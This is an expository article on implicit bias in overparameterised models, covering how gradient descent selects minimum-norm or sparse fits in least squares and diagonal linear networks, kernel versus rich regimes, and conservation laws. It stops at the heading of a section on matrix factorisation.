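# Which solutions overparameterised models select: implicit bias in matrix factorisation, normalised models, deep linear networks and two-layer networks

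## What does it mean for training to select a solution?

Modern machine learning models are usually overparameterised, meaning they have so many parameters, or weights, that many different settings of the weights fit the training data exactly. Implicit bias is the tendency of a training method to reach some equally good fits rather than others, even without an added penalty that favours them. Many papers call this "implicit regularisation".

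Training adjusts the weights to lower the training loss, which measures the model's error on the training examples. In regression, where the targets are real numbers, the usual loss is the sum of squared differences between predictions and targets. A setting of the weights with zero training error is called an interpolating solution. An overparameterised model typically has infinitely many interpolating solutions, and their predictions can differ greatly on every input outside the training set. All have zero loss, so the loss alone cannot explain why training reached one rather than another.

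*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made the puzzle hard to ignore. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained an image classifier with about 1.6 million weights on 50,000 small photographs, once with the true labels and once with random ones, and it reached 100% training accuracy both times. Its accuracy on new photographs was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78%, roughly chance for ten classes, after training on the random ones.

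A network that can memorise noise can also fit the real labels in many ways that predict poorly on new data, yet training did not end at one of these. A popular explanation is that training favours "simple" fits, though Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, object that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual fit to good prediction. Which fit training finds is a separate question from whether that fit predicts well, and it has clearer answers. It also matters in practice, because the choice of training algorithm changes the kind of solution found as well as the speed of finding it, as Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) reports that two standard optimisers found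 different kinds of solution even where early stopping had made their test performance similar.

### The basic case: least squares

Gradient descent is the standard training algorithm. It computes the gradient of the loss $L$, which points in the direction of steepest increase, and moves the weights $\theta$ a small distance the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same with a gradient computed from a random handful of examples at each step. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the weights follow the differential equation $\dot\theta = -\nabla L(\theta)$. Nobody trains a network by gradient flow, but it is much easier to analyse, and most exact results on implicit bias concern it.

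Take a linear model with weights $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and $n$ training examples, fewer than there are weights. Example $i$ has an input vector $a_i$ and a target $b_i$, and the model predicts $a_i \cdot x$. The squared loss and its gradient are

$$L(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_i (a_i \cdot x - b_i)^2, \qquad \nabla L(x) = \sum_i (a_i \cdot x - b_i)\, a_i .$$

The gradient is a weighted sum of the input vectors $a_i$, so it lies in the span of the inputs, the set of all such sums, whatever the errors are. Every step therefore lies in that span, and so does the total displacement from the starting point $x_0$.

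Suppose now that training converges to an interpolating solution $x^*$, and let $z$ be any other one. Both fit every example, so $a_i \cdot (z - x^*) = 0$ for all $i$: the difference $z - x^*$ is perpendicular to every input, and hence to the displacement $x^* - x_0$. Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|z - x_0\|^2 = \|x^* - x_0\|^2 + \|z - x^*\|^2 .$$

So $x^*$ is closer to the starting point than any other interpolating solution. When gradient descent starts at zero, it converges to the interpolating solution with the smallest Euclidean norm.

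The argument does not depend on the step size or the values of the errors, and a step computed from only some of the examples still lies in the span. Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, therefore extend it to SGD, to momentum methods started from zero, and to every loss that reaches its minimum at exactly one finite prediction. The argument does assume that training converges to a fit. This is easy to check for gradient flow on least squares, because the errors shrink exponentially, but selection and convergence are logically distinct, as Zhao (2026) stresses in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Many theorems about harder models describe the selected solution only under the assumption that training converges to zero error.

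### An example with two weights

Suppose there is a single training example, with input $(1, 2)$ and target 5. The interpolating solutions are the points on the line $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$.

At $(0,0)$ the prediction is 5 too low and the gradient is $-5\,(1,2)$. With step size 0.1, gradient descent moves to $(0.5, 1)$, $(0.75, 1.5)$ and then $(0.875, 1.75)$. The error halves at each step and the weights approach $(1, 2)$. A step size of 0.2 would reach that point in one step. From $(3, 0)$ the prediction is only 2 too low, and gradient descent moves in the same direction until it fits the data at $(3.4, 0.8)$. This is the closest fit to $(3, 0)$, though it is farther from the origin than $(1, 2)$.

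Neither start leads to the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which is the sum of the weights' absolute values. That fit, $(0, 2.5)$, is sparse, meaning that some of its weights are exactly zero.

| Fit | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values | How training can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 2)$ | 2.24 | 3 | gradient descent from $(0,0)$ |
| $(3.4, 0.8)$ | 3.49 | 4.2 | gradient descent from $(3,0)$ |
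| $(0, 2.5)$ | 2.5 | 2.5 | coordinate descent from $(0,0)$ |

Coordinate descent, the algorithm in the last row, changes only one weight at each step, the one along which the loss falls fastest. Here the slope along $x_2$ is always twice the slope along $x_1$, so $x_1$ never changes. According to *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023), coordinate descent also ends near the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm in larger problems, while gradient descent minimises the Euclidean norm.

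For a linear model with squared loss, the curvature is the same at every point, as Zhang and colleagues note. The common suggestion that training settles in flat regions, where the loss curves gently, therefore cannot explain why it selects one fit over another in this example.

However, an explicit penalty can reproduce the outcome exactly in the limit. Ridge regression adds $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|x\|^2$ to the loss, and its solution here, $\frac{5}{5+\lambda}(1,2)$, tends to $(1,2)$ as $\lambda$ shrinks to zero. Zhao proves that the ridge solution tends to the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm in any solvable least-squares problem. This norm is therefore an implicit regulariser, meaning a function that the selected fit minimises among all fits. Such a function need not exist for every model.

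### What a claim of implicit bias has to specify

A claim about which solution training selects needs to specify the model and its parameterisation, the loss, the starting point, the algorithm, and when training stops, because changing any of these can change the solution. Even for a model with two weights, "gradient descent finds the smallest solution" is therefore incomplete.

The example showed the effect of the starting point and the algorithm. The effect of parameterisation, the way the predictor is written in terms of trained weights, is less obvious. Suppose we set $x_1 = u_1^2$ and $x_2 = u_2^2$, and run gradient flow on $u_1$ and $u_2$ from a small positive start. The set of fits with positive weights and the loss as a function of $x$ do not change, but the endpoint now lies close to $(0, 2.5)$.

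The choice of loss matters most when no finite weights minimise it. Squared loss reaches zero at a finite prediction, but the logistic loss, common in classification, keeps falling as correct predictions grow more confident. The weights therefore grow without bound, and only their direction can converge. For a linear classifier on separable data, it converges to the direction of largest margin. Stopping time also matters with such losses. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, points out that for some linear networks, training from a large initialisation to a fixed small loss minimises a different norm from the one that determines the solution in the limit of infinite training time.

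Exact answers exist mostly where the task, network and training algorithm are all simple. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes rigorous analysis as generally limited to tasks such as matrix factorisation, to shallow or linear networks, and to gradient flow or full-batch descent, all of which differ noticeably from what practitioners use.

### A proof pattern

The least-squares proof has a second form that carries over to other models. Consider the constrained problem

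$$\min_x \tfrac12 \|x\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i \cdot x = b_i \ \text{ for all } i .$$

The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions are the first-order conditions for an optimum under constraints, a generalisation of Lagrange multipliers. For this problem, they require that $x$ satisfy the constraints and that $x = \sum_i \nu_i a_i$ for some numbers $\nu_i$, which means that $x$ lies in the span of the inputs. The constraints hold once the training error is zero, and $x$ stays in the span throughout training if it starts at zero. Since the problem is convex, a point that meets both conditions is the optimum.

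Gunasekar, Woodworth and colleagues (2017) gave the argument in this form in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization*, as a warm-up to a harder theorem, and Gerbelot and colleagues turned it into a general method. The first step is to find a set that the training path cannot leave, whatever the errors are. The second is to look for a constrained optimisation problem whose KKT conditions are exactly that the solution lies in this set and has zero training error.

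The recipe can fail in three ways. First, the set may be too large. With $n$ equations to satisfy, an $n$-dimensional set usually contains only one fit, but a set that fills the whole space excludes none. Second, the set may be curved, so that a finite step along a tangent leaves it. This is why Gunasekar and colleagues use gradient flow for their main theorem. Third, if the constrained problem is not convex, a KKT point may not be even a local optimum.

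### Homogeneous models and the size of a matrix

Most of the models below are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all weights by any positive number $c$ multiplies the output by $c^L$ for some fixed order $L$. A linear model has order 1, and a product $uv$ of two trained weights has order 2. A plain network of $L$ layers without bias terms has order $L$ if its units are linear or ReLUs, which output $\max(0, z)$. Networks with residual connections, which let a signal skip layers, are generally not homogeneous.

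Gradient descent on a linear model can start at exactly zero, but in a homogeneous model such as $uv$, the derivatives with respect to $u$ and $v$ are $v$ and $u$. Both are zero at $(0,0)$, so training that starts there never moves. The theorems for such models therefore assume that training starts a small distance from zero, measured by the initialisation scale $\alpha$, and describe what happens as $\alpha$ tends to zero.

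When the unknown is a matrix, it can be small in several senses. Any matrix acts on vectors as a rotation or reflection, then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation or reflection. The stretch factors are its singular values. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, which equals the Euclidean norm of the matrix's entries.

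These measures can rank the same fits differently. Suppose the data fix both diagonal entries of a symmetric $2 \times 2$ matrix at 2 and leave the off-diagonal entry $t$ free. For $t$ between $-2$ and $2$, the singular values are $2 + |t|$ and $2 - |t|$. The Frobenius norm is smallest at $t = 0$, the nuclear norm is 4 throughout this range, and the rank is 2 except at $t = \pm 2$, where it is 1. Gradient descent on the entries themselves, started from zero, leaves $t$ at 0 because no training example involves it. This fit has the smallest Frobenius norm, but it is useless for predicting a missing entry. It is much harder to determine whether training a product of two matrices does better, and by which of these measures.

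### Conserved quantities

For models built from products, the set that the path cannot leave often comes from a conserved quantity, a function of the weights that gradient flow leaves unchanged throughout training. Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2023), in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow*, give a general theory, and their simplest example is the product $uv$. Let $g$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the product. By the chain rule, gradient flow obeys $\dot u = -g v$ and $\dot v = -g u$, so

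$$\frac{d}{dt}(u^2 - v^2) = 2u\dot u - 2v\dot v = -2guv + 2guv = 0 .$$

The factor $g$ cancels, so the law holds for any data and any differentiable loss.

The law and the condition of zero error together determine the endpoint. Let the target be $uv = 2$. A start at $(\sqrt3, 0)$ has $u^2 - v^2 = 3$, and the flow ends at $(2, 1)$. A start at two equal, tiny positive weights has $u^2 - v^2 = 0$, and the flow ends at $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$. The product is zero or nearly zero at both starts and 2 at both ends, but the final weights still depend on the starting weights. This dependence has no effect on predictions when there is a single product, but with many products it can decide which predictor training finds.

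Least squares also has conserved quantities. In the two-weight example, training never changes $2x_1 - x_2$, which is 0 at $(0,0)$ and $(1,2)$, and 6 at $(3,0)$ and $(3.4, 0.8)$. This law depends on the input $(1,2)$ but holds for steps of any size. The law for $uv$ holds for all data, but a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies $u^2 - v^2$ by $1 - \eta^2 g^2$, which moves it slightly towards zero.

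Such laws also hold beyond toy models. In *Transformative or Conservative?*, Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025) derive them for residual networks and for transformers, the architecture behind current language models. *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026) gives a general bound on the drift under SGD. If gradients and curvature stay bounded and the step size is constant, the drift grows at most in proportion to the number of steps times the square of the step size. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps therefore halves the bound while covering about the same stretch of gradient flow.

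## How do the parameterisation and the starting point decide which linear regressor is found?

In the two-weight example, replacing each weight by a square moved the endpoint of training from $(1,2)$ to a point near $(0,2.5)$, although the loss as a function of the coefficients had not changed. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out exactly why, for linear models whose coefficients have the form

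$$x_j = w_{+,j}^2 - w_{-,j}^2, \qquad j = 1, \dots, d .$$

Such a model is called a diagonal linear network because its units are linear and its weight matrices are diagonal. Each input passes through its own chain of weights and is combined with the others only in the final sum. The model can still represent every linear predictor, because the second square allows negative coefficients. The second square also lets training start at $x = 0$ with every weight equal to some $\alpha > 0$, whereas a model with one square per coefficient would be stuck there.

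### From gradient flow to a regulariser

Let $g_j = \sum_i (a_i \cdot x - b_i)\,a_{ij}$ be the derivative of the squared loss with respect to $x_j$, where $a_{ij}$ is entry $j$ of the input $a_i$. By the chain rule, gradient flow on the weights obeys

$$\dot w_{+,j} = -2 g_j\, w_{+,j}, \qquad \dot w_{-,j} = 2 g_j\, w_{-,j} .$$

Each weight grows or shrinks in proportion to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials:

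$$w_{\pm,j}(t) = \alpha\, e^{\pm 2 s_j(t)}, \qquad s_j(t) = -\int_0^t g_j \, d\tau = \sum_i \nu_i(t)\, a_{ij} .$$

Here $\nu_i(t)$ is the error on example $i$, target minus prediction, accumulated up to time $t$. Subtracting the squares gives

$$x_j(t) = \alpha^2\left(e^{4 s_j} - e^{-4 s_j}\right) = 2\alpha^2 \sinh\big(4 s_j(t)\big) .$$

Ordinary least squares started from zero and the squared model each accumulate a vector $s$ in the span of the inputs. Ordinary least squares uses the entries of $s$ directly as coefficients, $x_j = s_j$, while the squared model applies sinh to each entry, which stretches large entries far more than small ones.

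This is the first step of the proof pattern from the previous section: the path cannot leave the curved surface of points $2\alpha^2\sinh(4s)$ with $s$ in the span. The second step calls for a function whose gradient at those points lies in the span. Inverting the sinh gives $4 s_j = \operatorname{arcsinh}(x_j / 2\alpha^2)$, so a function with this derivative will do, and integration produces

$$Q_\alpha(x) = \alpha^2 \sum_j q\!\left(\frac{x_j}{\alpha^2}\right), \qquad q(z) = 2 - \sqrt{4 + z^2} + z \operatorname{arcsinh}\frac{z}{2} .$$

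$Q_\alpha$ is convex, so a KKT point is the optimum. Therefore, if gradient flow reaches zero training error, it ends at the fit with the smallest $Q_\alpha$. Woodworth and colleagues assume that it reaches zero error, but this assumption is no longer needed because the flow has been shown to converge at every depth as long as a fit exists. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) restates these convergence results and extends the analysis to finite step sizes and SGD.

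The same calculation has a geometric reading. Differentiating $\operatorname{arcsinh}(x_j/2\alpha^2) = 4s_j$ with respect to time gives

$$\frac{d}{dt} \nabla Q_\alpha(x) = -4 g, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \dot x_j = -4\sqrt{x_j^2 + 4\alpha^4}\; g_j .$$

An equation of the first kind describes a mirror flow, which is gradient flow with distance measured by a chosen convex function, here $Q_\alpha$. Choosing $\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ instead would return ordinary gradient flow, up to speed. As Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, explain, a mirror flow that fits the data ends at the fit with the smallest Bregman divergence from its starting point $x_0$,

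$$Q(x) - Q(x_0) - \nabla Q(x_0)\cdot(x - x_0),$$

which for $Q = \tfrac12\|x\|^2$ is half the squared distance. So the least-squares result, "the closest fit to the start", survives with a different notion of closeness. At $x_0 = 0$ the gradient of $Q_\alpha$ vanishes and the divergence is $Q_\alpha$ itself. The parameterisation and the starting point both enter through this one function, which is why *Optimization by Reparametrization* (2026) describes the bias as a joint product of algorithm, parameterisation and initialisation. Not every parameterisation has such a function.

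### Kernel and rich regimes

In the second form of the mirror equation, $\alpha$ controls how much a coefficient's response to the gradient depends on its size. When $\alpha^2$ is much larger than every coefficient, the square root is close to $2\alpha^2$, so all coefficients respond at about the same rate, $8\alpha^2$, and the model behaves like ordinary least squares. When $\alpha^2$ is tiny, the rate is about $4|x_j|$, so a coefficient that is already large moves quickly and one near zero hardly moves.

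$Q_\alpha$ has matching limits. For small $z$, $q(z) \approx z^2/4$, so for large $\alpha$ the regulariser is proportional to $\sum_j x_j^2$ and training selects the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm. For large $|z|$, $q(z)$ grows like $|z|\log|z|$. Dividing $Q_\alpha$ by $\log(1/\alpha^2)$, which does not change its minimiser, gives

$$\frac{Q_\alpha(x)}{\log(1/\alpha^2)} = \sum_j |x_j| + O\!\left(\frac{1}{\log(1/\alpha^2)}\right),$$

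and as $\alpha \to 0$ training selects the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

For the single equation $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$, the endpoint satisfies $\operatorname{arcsinh}(x_2/2\alpha^2) = 2\operatorname{arcsinh}(x_1/2\alpha^2)$. Solving the two equations together gives the following endpoints.

| $\alpha^2$ | Endpoint | Euclidean norm | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $(0.999, 2.000)$ | 2.24 | 3.00 |
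| 1 | $(0.925, 2.038)$ | 2.24 | 2.96 |
| 0.01 | $(0.155, 2.422)$ | 2.43 | 2.58 |
| 0.0001 | $(0.016, 2.492)$ | 2.49 | 2.51 |

All four runs start from the same predictor, $x = 0$. They differ only in the size of the weights that cancel to produce it.

The two ends of the table illustrate a distinction that applies to neural networks generally. Close to its starting weights $w_0$, any smooth model is approximately linear in its weights,

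$$f(w) \approx f(w_0) + \nabla f(w_0)\cdot(w - w_0),$$

and the derivatives $\nabla f(w_0)$ act as fixed features of the input. The inner product of these features for two inputs $a$ and $a'$ is the tangent kernel; here it equals $8\alpha^2\, a\cdot a'$ at the start. In the kernel regime, also called lazy, the tangent kernel barely changes during training, and training picks the fit that a linear model with those fixed features would pick. In the rich regime the features themselves change. With $\alpha = 10$, moving a coefficient from 0 to 2 takes a change of only 0.05 in each of its two weights. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the positive weight has to grow about 140-fold.

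Woodworth and colleagues built on an earlier result of Chizat and colleagues that, under technical conditions, a homogeneous model of any width enters the kernel regime as its initialisation scale goes to infinity. Their analysis of the diagonal network describes the transition between the kernel and rich regimes exactly. It also shows that the regimes are qualitatively different, because no kernel has the $\ell_1$ norm as its norm, and so no model with fixed features reproduces the rich limit.

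Nonlinear networks show the transition too. Woodworth and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on handwritten digits, multiplying a standard random initialisation by $\alpha$. Every run reached 100% training accuracy, but the test error was about 1.4% for $\alpha \le 2$ and about 2.4% for $\alpha \ge 50$. Training only the output layer, on top of fixed random features, gave 2.7%, so most of the benefit of training the hidden layer disappeared at large $\alpha$. This experiment used SGD and a classification loss, so the $Q_\alpha$ theorem does not cover it.

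### How small is small enough?

The error term $1/\log(1/\alpha^2)$ shrinks very slowly as $\alpha$ decreases. Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for $Q_\alpha$ to be proportional to the $\ell_1$ norm within a relative error $\epsilon$ for all vectors, $\alpha$ must be below $d^{-1/4 - 1/(8\epsilon)}$, which is exponentially small in $1/\epsilon$. With 1,000 coefficients, $\alpha$ must be below about $3 \times 10^{-5}$ for a 10% error and $6 \times 10^{-9}$ for a 5% error. The kernel limit is much easier to reach, since a polynomially large $\alpha$ is enough.

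The effect in the table is less drastic, though, since cutting $\alpha^2$ by a factor of 100 cut $x_1$ by a factor of only about ten. The regulariser can approximate the $\ell_1$ norm poorly even when its minimiser is already close to the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. *Linear regression with overparameterized linear neural networks* (Matt and Stöger, 2025) assumes that this fit, $x^*$, is unique and shows that, for fixed data, the distance of the endpoint from $x^*$ shrinks like $(\alpha^2)^{1-\varrho}$, with matching upper and lower bounds. The number $\varrho$ lies between 0 and 1 and is defined using the changes to the coefficients that leave every prediction on the training set intact. It is the most that such a change can reduce the total absolute value of the nonzero entries of $x^*$ per unit of absolute value it adds to the other entries. In the example, raising $x_1$ by 1 lowers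 $x_2$ by one half, so $\varrho = 1/2$ and the error is proportional to $\alpha$.

When $\varrho$ is near 1, reducing the error requires a much smaller $\alpha$. If the input were $(1, 1.1)$ instead of $(1, 2)$, then $\varrho = 1/1.1$, and reducing the error tenfold would require dividing $\alpha^2$ by $10^{11}$. Matt and Stöger found $\varrho$ very close to 1 in their simulations with noisy targets. At depth 2, $\alpha$ may therefore need to be exponentially small in hard cases, but not for every data set.

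A third layer removes most of the difficulty. Take $x_j = w_{+,j}^L - w_{-,j}^L$ with $L \ge 3$ and all weights again starting at $\alpha$. The flow now gives

$$w_{\pm,j} = \alpha\,(1 \mp z_j)^{-1/(L-2)}, \qquad z_j = L(L-2)\,\alpha^{L-2} s_j .$$

These weights reach infinity at $z_j = 1$, whereas the weights of the two-layer model grow only exponentially. In the example, $z_2 = 2z_1$ because the second input entry is twice the first. By the time $x_2$ reaches 2.5 in the three-layer model, $z_2$ is nearly 1 and $z_1$ nearly $1/2$, so the positive weight behind $x_1$ has only doubled, from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha$, and $x_1$ is about $7.7\alpha^3$. In the two-layer model, the weight behind $x_1$ grows by the square root of the factor by which the weight behind $x_2$ grows, and this square root is also unbounded as $\alpha \to 0$. Starting from $\alpha^3 = 0.0001$, the three-layer model ends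 with $x_1 \approx 0.0007$, while the two-layer model with $\alpha^2 = 0.0001$ ended with 0.016.

In general, the error from depth 3 onwards is proportional to $\alpha^L$, as Wind, Antun and Hansen (2023) also proved in *Implicit regularization in AI meets generalized hardness of approximation in optimization*. Awkward data can still increase the error through the constant of proportionality, which rises from 7.7 to about 1,300 when the input is $(1, 1.1)$. Wind and colleagues show that no single constant works for all data sets.

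A small start slows training because the flow begins near a saddle point at zero. Before any coefficient has grown, the errors are roughly constant, and the equations above give an escape time proportional to $\log(1/\alpha)$ at depth 2 but to $\alpha^{-(L-2)}$ for deeper models. The sharper selection at depth 3 therefore comes with slower training. *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks* (2024) compared three six-layer networks that differed in their starting weights and found that those with larger starting weights converged faster.

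Berthier (2025), in *Diagonal Linear Networks and the Lasso Regularization Path*, shows that the whole training path of a diagonal linear network from a small initialisation is closely related to the solutions of the lasso, which is least squares with an added $\ell_1$ penalty. Training time corresponds to the inverse of the penalty strength. The match is exact if the lasso solutions satisfy a monotonicity condition and approximate otherwise. Stopping early therefore gives roughly the predictor that a stronger $\ell_1$ penalty would give.

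### Why more layers keep the same limit

Woodworth and colleagues prove that, for the model with $L$th powers, gradient flow on squared loss finds the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm as $\alpha \to 0$, at every depth. It does not minimise the representation cost, which is the smallest sum of squared weights with which a network can compute a given function. For this model the cost equals $\sum_j |x_j|^{2/L}$. From $L = 3$ on, it penalises many small coefficients more heavily than the $\ell_1$ norm does, so minimising it would favour sparser fits. Training with an explicit penalty on squared weights would minimise this cost, which also arises under logistic loss.

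The reason is the bound $|z_j| \le 1$. Since $x_j$ is $\alpha^L$ times a function of $z_j$, a coefficient can stay away from zero as $\alpha \to 0$ only if $z_j$ tends to $1$ or $-1$, according to its sign. For all other coefficients, $z_j$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. Since $z$ is also always in the span of the inputs, these are the KKT conditions for the smallest $\ell_1$ norm. Depth changes how abruptly a coefficient grows as $|z_j|$ approaches $1$, but this threshold is the same for all coefficients.

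A case with three coefficients separates the two candidates. Let the data require

$$x_1 + 0.4x_3 = 1, \qquad x_2 + 0.4x_3 = 1 .$$

The fit $(0, 0, 2.5)$ is the sparsest, and at depth 3 its representation cost is 1.84, compared with 2 for $(1, 1, 0)$. But gradient flow from a tiny equal start goes to $(1, 1, 0)$, which has the smaller $\ell_1$ norm, 2 rather than 2.5. The initial pull on the three coefficients is 1, 1 and 0.8, so the first two cross the threshold together and fit the data before the third has grown. The gradient then vanishes, and the third coefficient stays small. Small initialisation therefore gives a sparse fit when the fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm is sparse, but that fit may not be the sparsest.

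Wind and colleagues show that if several fits share the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, the flow at depth 2 approaches the one with the largest entropy, $-\sum_j |x_j| \log |x_j|$. At greater depth, it approaches the one with the largest $\sum_j |x_j|^{2/L}$, whereas an explicit weight penalty would minimise this sum. For $x_1 + x_2 = 1$, the flow ends at $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, while the penalty would pick $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$.

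### Why the nearest weights are the wrong answer

Least squares ends at the fit closest to its starting point, but a depth-2 diagonal network does not, in general, end at the fit whose *weights* are closest to their starting point. Woodworth and colleagues showed this by comparing distance in weight space with the exact answer, $Q_\alpha$. Both have the same limits, Euclidean for large $\alpha$ and $\ell_1$ for small $\alpha$, but they differ in between, and distance in weight space approaches the $\ell_1$ norm at a polynomial rate in $\alpha$, while $Q_\alpha$ does so at a logarithmic rate.

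For $x_1 + 2x_2 = 5$ and $\alpha^2 = 0.01$, the weights nearest the starting point that fit the data give the coefficients $(0.031, 2.485)$. Gradient flow ends at $(0.155, 2.422)$, where $x_1$ is five times as large.

The Pythagoras argument fails because the steps no longer lie in a fixed flat space. In the diagonal network, the gradient with respect to $w_{+,j}$ contains the factor $w_{+,j}$, so the available directions change as the weights do. At the nearest fit, the total displacement must lie along the gradient directions at the endpoint. For a single example with input $a$, this gives weights of the form $\alpha/(1 - \lambda a_j)$ for some number $\lambda$. The flow instead adds up the gradient directions along its path, which gives weights of exponential form.

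### The sparse-regression experiment

The difference between the two limits matters because it can affect how well the model predicts, as Woodworth and colleagues showed on a standard problem. The inputs are vectors of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. The true coefficient vector has only $r$ nonzero entries, each equal to $1/\sqrt r$, and the targets have noise of variance 0.01. With fewer examples than coefficients, every value of $\alpha$ leads to a fit with zero training error.

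The fit with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm predicts well once the number of examples is of order $r \log d$, whereas the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm needs a number of order $d$. Azulay and colleagues used $d = 1000$, $r = 5$ and 100 examples in their version of the experiment, for which $r \log d$ is only about 35. The Euclidean fit fails here because it lies in the span of the 100 inputs, a random 100-dimensional subspace of a 1000-dimensional space. Such a subspace captures on average a tenth of the squared length of the true vector, so the fit misses the other nine tenths however precisely it matches the training data.

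The success of the $\ell_1$ norm depends on a property of the inputs called the null space property. It requires that any nonzero change of coefficients that leaves the predictions on all training examples unchanged has more total absolute value outside any small set of coordinates than inside it. *Compressive Sensing* (2026) states that when this property holds, deep diagonal networks lean towards sparse solutions, even though the loss has no term that favours sparsity.

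Woodworth and colleagues also recorded, for each number of examples, the largest $\alpha$ that kept the error on new data below 0.025. When the number of examples was close to the minimum at which the $\ell_1$ fit works, $\alpha$ had to be extremely small. With slightly more examples, a much larger $\alpha$ sufficed, and so did a larger starting size $\alpha^L$ in deeper models. They conclude that one should train at the edge of the rich regime, with the largest $\alpha$ that still gives good predictions. Their experiments with nonlinear networks are consistent with this advice, since the standard initialisation was near that edge.

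The experiment favours sparsity by design. If the true vector had a thousand entries of comparable size, the $\ell_1$ bias would have no such advantage.

### Unequal layers and wide networks

So far one number has described the start. Azulay and colleagues let the two layers differ: $x_j = u_{+,j}v_{+,j} - u_{-,j}v_{-,j}$, with the positive and negative parts starting at the same values $u_0$ and $v_0$. The exact regulariser is again $Q_\alpha$, up to a constant factor, with $\alpha^2$ replaced by

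$$\frac{u_0^2 + v_0^2}{2} = |u_0 v_0|\,\frac{1 + s^2}{1 - s^2}, \qquad s = \frac{|v_0| - |u_0|}{|v_0| + |u_0|} .$$

Azulay and colleagues call $|u_0v_0|$ the scale and $s$ the shape of the initialisation. If the layers are balanced, $s = 0$ and only the scale matters. If one layer starts much larger than the other, $s$ approaches $\pm 1$ and the model can stay in the kernel regime even as the scale goes to zero. In the running example with a scale of 0.01, starting from $u_0 = v_0 = 0.1$ leads to the endpoint $(0.155, 2.422)$, as before, but starting from $u_0 = 1$ and $v_0 = 0.01$ leads to about $(0.81, 2.09)$. In the sparse-regression problem, they likewise found high error at very small scales once the shape was close to 1.

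The starting weights may also differ between coefficients. At depth 2, multiplying one coefficient's starting weights by a fixed factor $c$ changes the kernel limit to a weighted Euclidean norm. It does not affect the rich limit, because the ratio of $\log(1/c\alpha)$ to $\log(1/\alpha)$ tends to 1. The rich limit does change if the starting weights shrink at different *rates*. For that case, *Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (2026) derives a weighted $\ell_1$ norm, with weights set by the rates.

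For three or more layers even a fixed factor matters. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, studied deep networks with generic, unequal starting weights and found that the limit is

$$\sum_j \left(t_j^+ \max(x_j, 0) + t_j^- \max(-x_j, 0)\right),$$

an $\ell_1$ norm with a separate price for each coefficient and each sign. They explain it as a race. Every coefficient has a distance to cover before it becomes noticeable, fixed by its starting weights, and a speed, fixed by how strongly its input correlates with the remaining error. The coefficient that arrives first grows and reduces the error, and the race then resumes for the others.

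At depth 3, tripling all the starting weights of one coefficient cuts its distance to a third. If we do this to $x_1$ in the running example, the fit $(5, 0)$ has distance $5/3$ and $(0, 2.5)$ still has distance 2.5, so training from a tiny start now ends near $(5, 0)$. The theorem that every depth leads to the plain $\ell_1$ norm therefore depends on all coefficients having equal starting weights, a condition that is easy to overlook because it does not matter at depth 2.

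Increasing the width has much the same effect as making the layers unequal. Suppose each coefficient is a sum of $k$ products, $x_j = \sum_{l=1}^k U_{jl}V_{jl}$, and all weights start as independent Gaussian numbers with variance $\alpha^2$. The products have random signs and largely cancel, so the initial coefficient has size about $\alpha^2\sqrt k$. The squared weights are never negative, so their sum grows like $\alpha^2 k$. Woodworth and colleagues prove that as $k$ grows and the initial coefficients shrink to zero, the selected fit minimises $Q_\mu$, where $\mu^2$ is the limit of $\alpha^2 k/2$. With $k = 10{,}000$ and $\alpha = 0.03$, the coefficients start near 0.09 but $\mu^2$ is 4.5, which is well into the kernel regime. A wide network can therefore be in the kernel regime even when its initial weights are small and its output is nearly zero, and reaching the rich regime requires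 smaller initial weights as the network widens.

The theorem also covers a product of two matrices, $UV^\top$, if the measurement matrices commute, meaning that the order of multiplication does not matter. Such matrices share a set of axes, along which the problem splits into separate coefficients. $Q_\mu$ then applies to the spectrum of the product, and its limits are the nuclear norm for small $\mu$ and the Frobenius norm for large $\mu$. Measurements that each reveal a single entry of a matrix do not commute, so the theorem does not cover filling in missing entries.

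## Does matrix factorisation find the smallest nuclear norm or the lowest rank?

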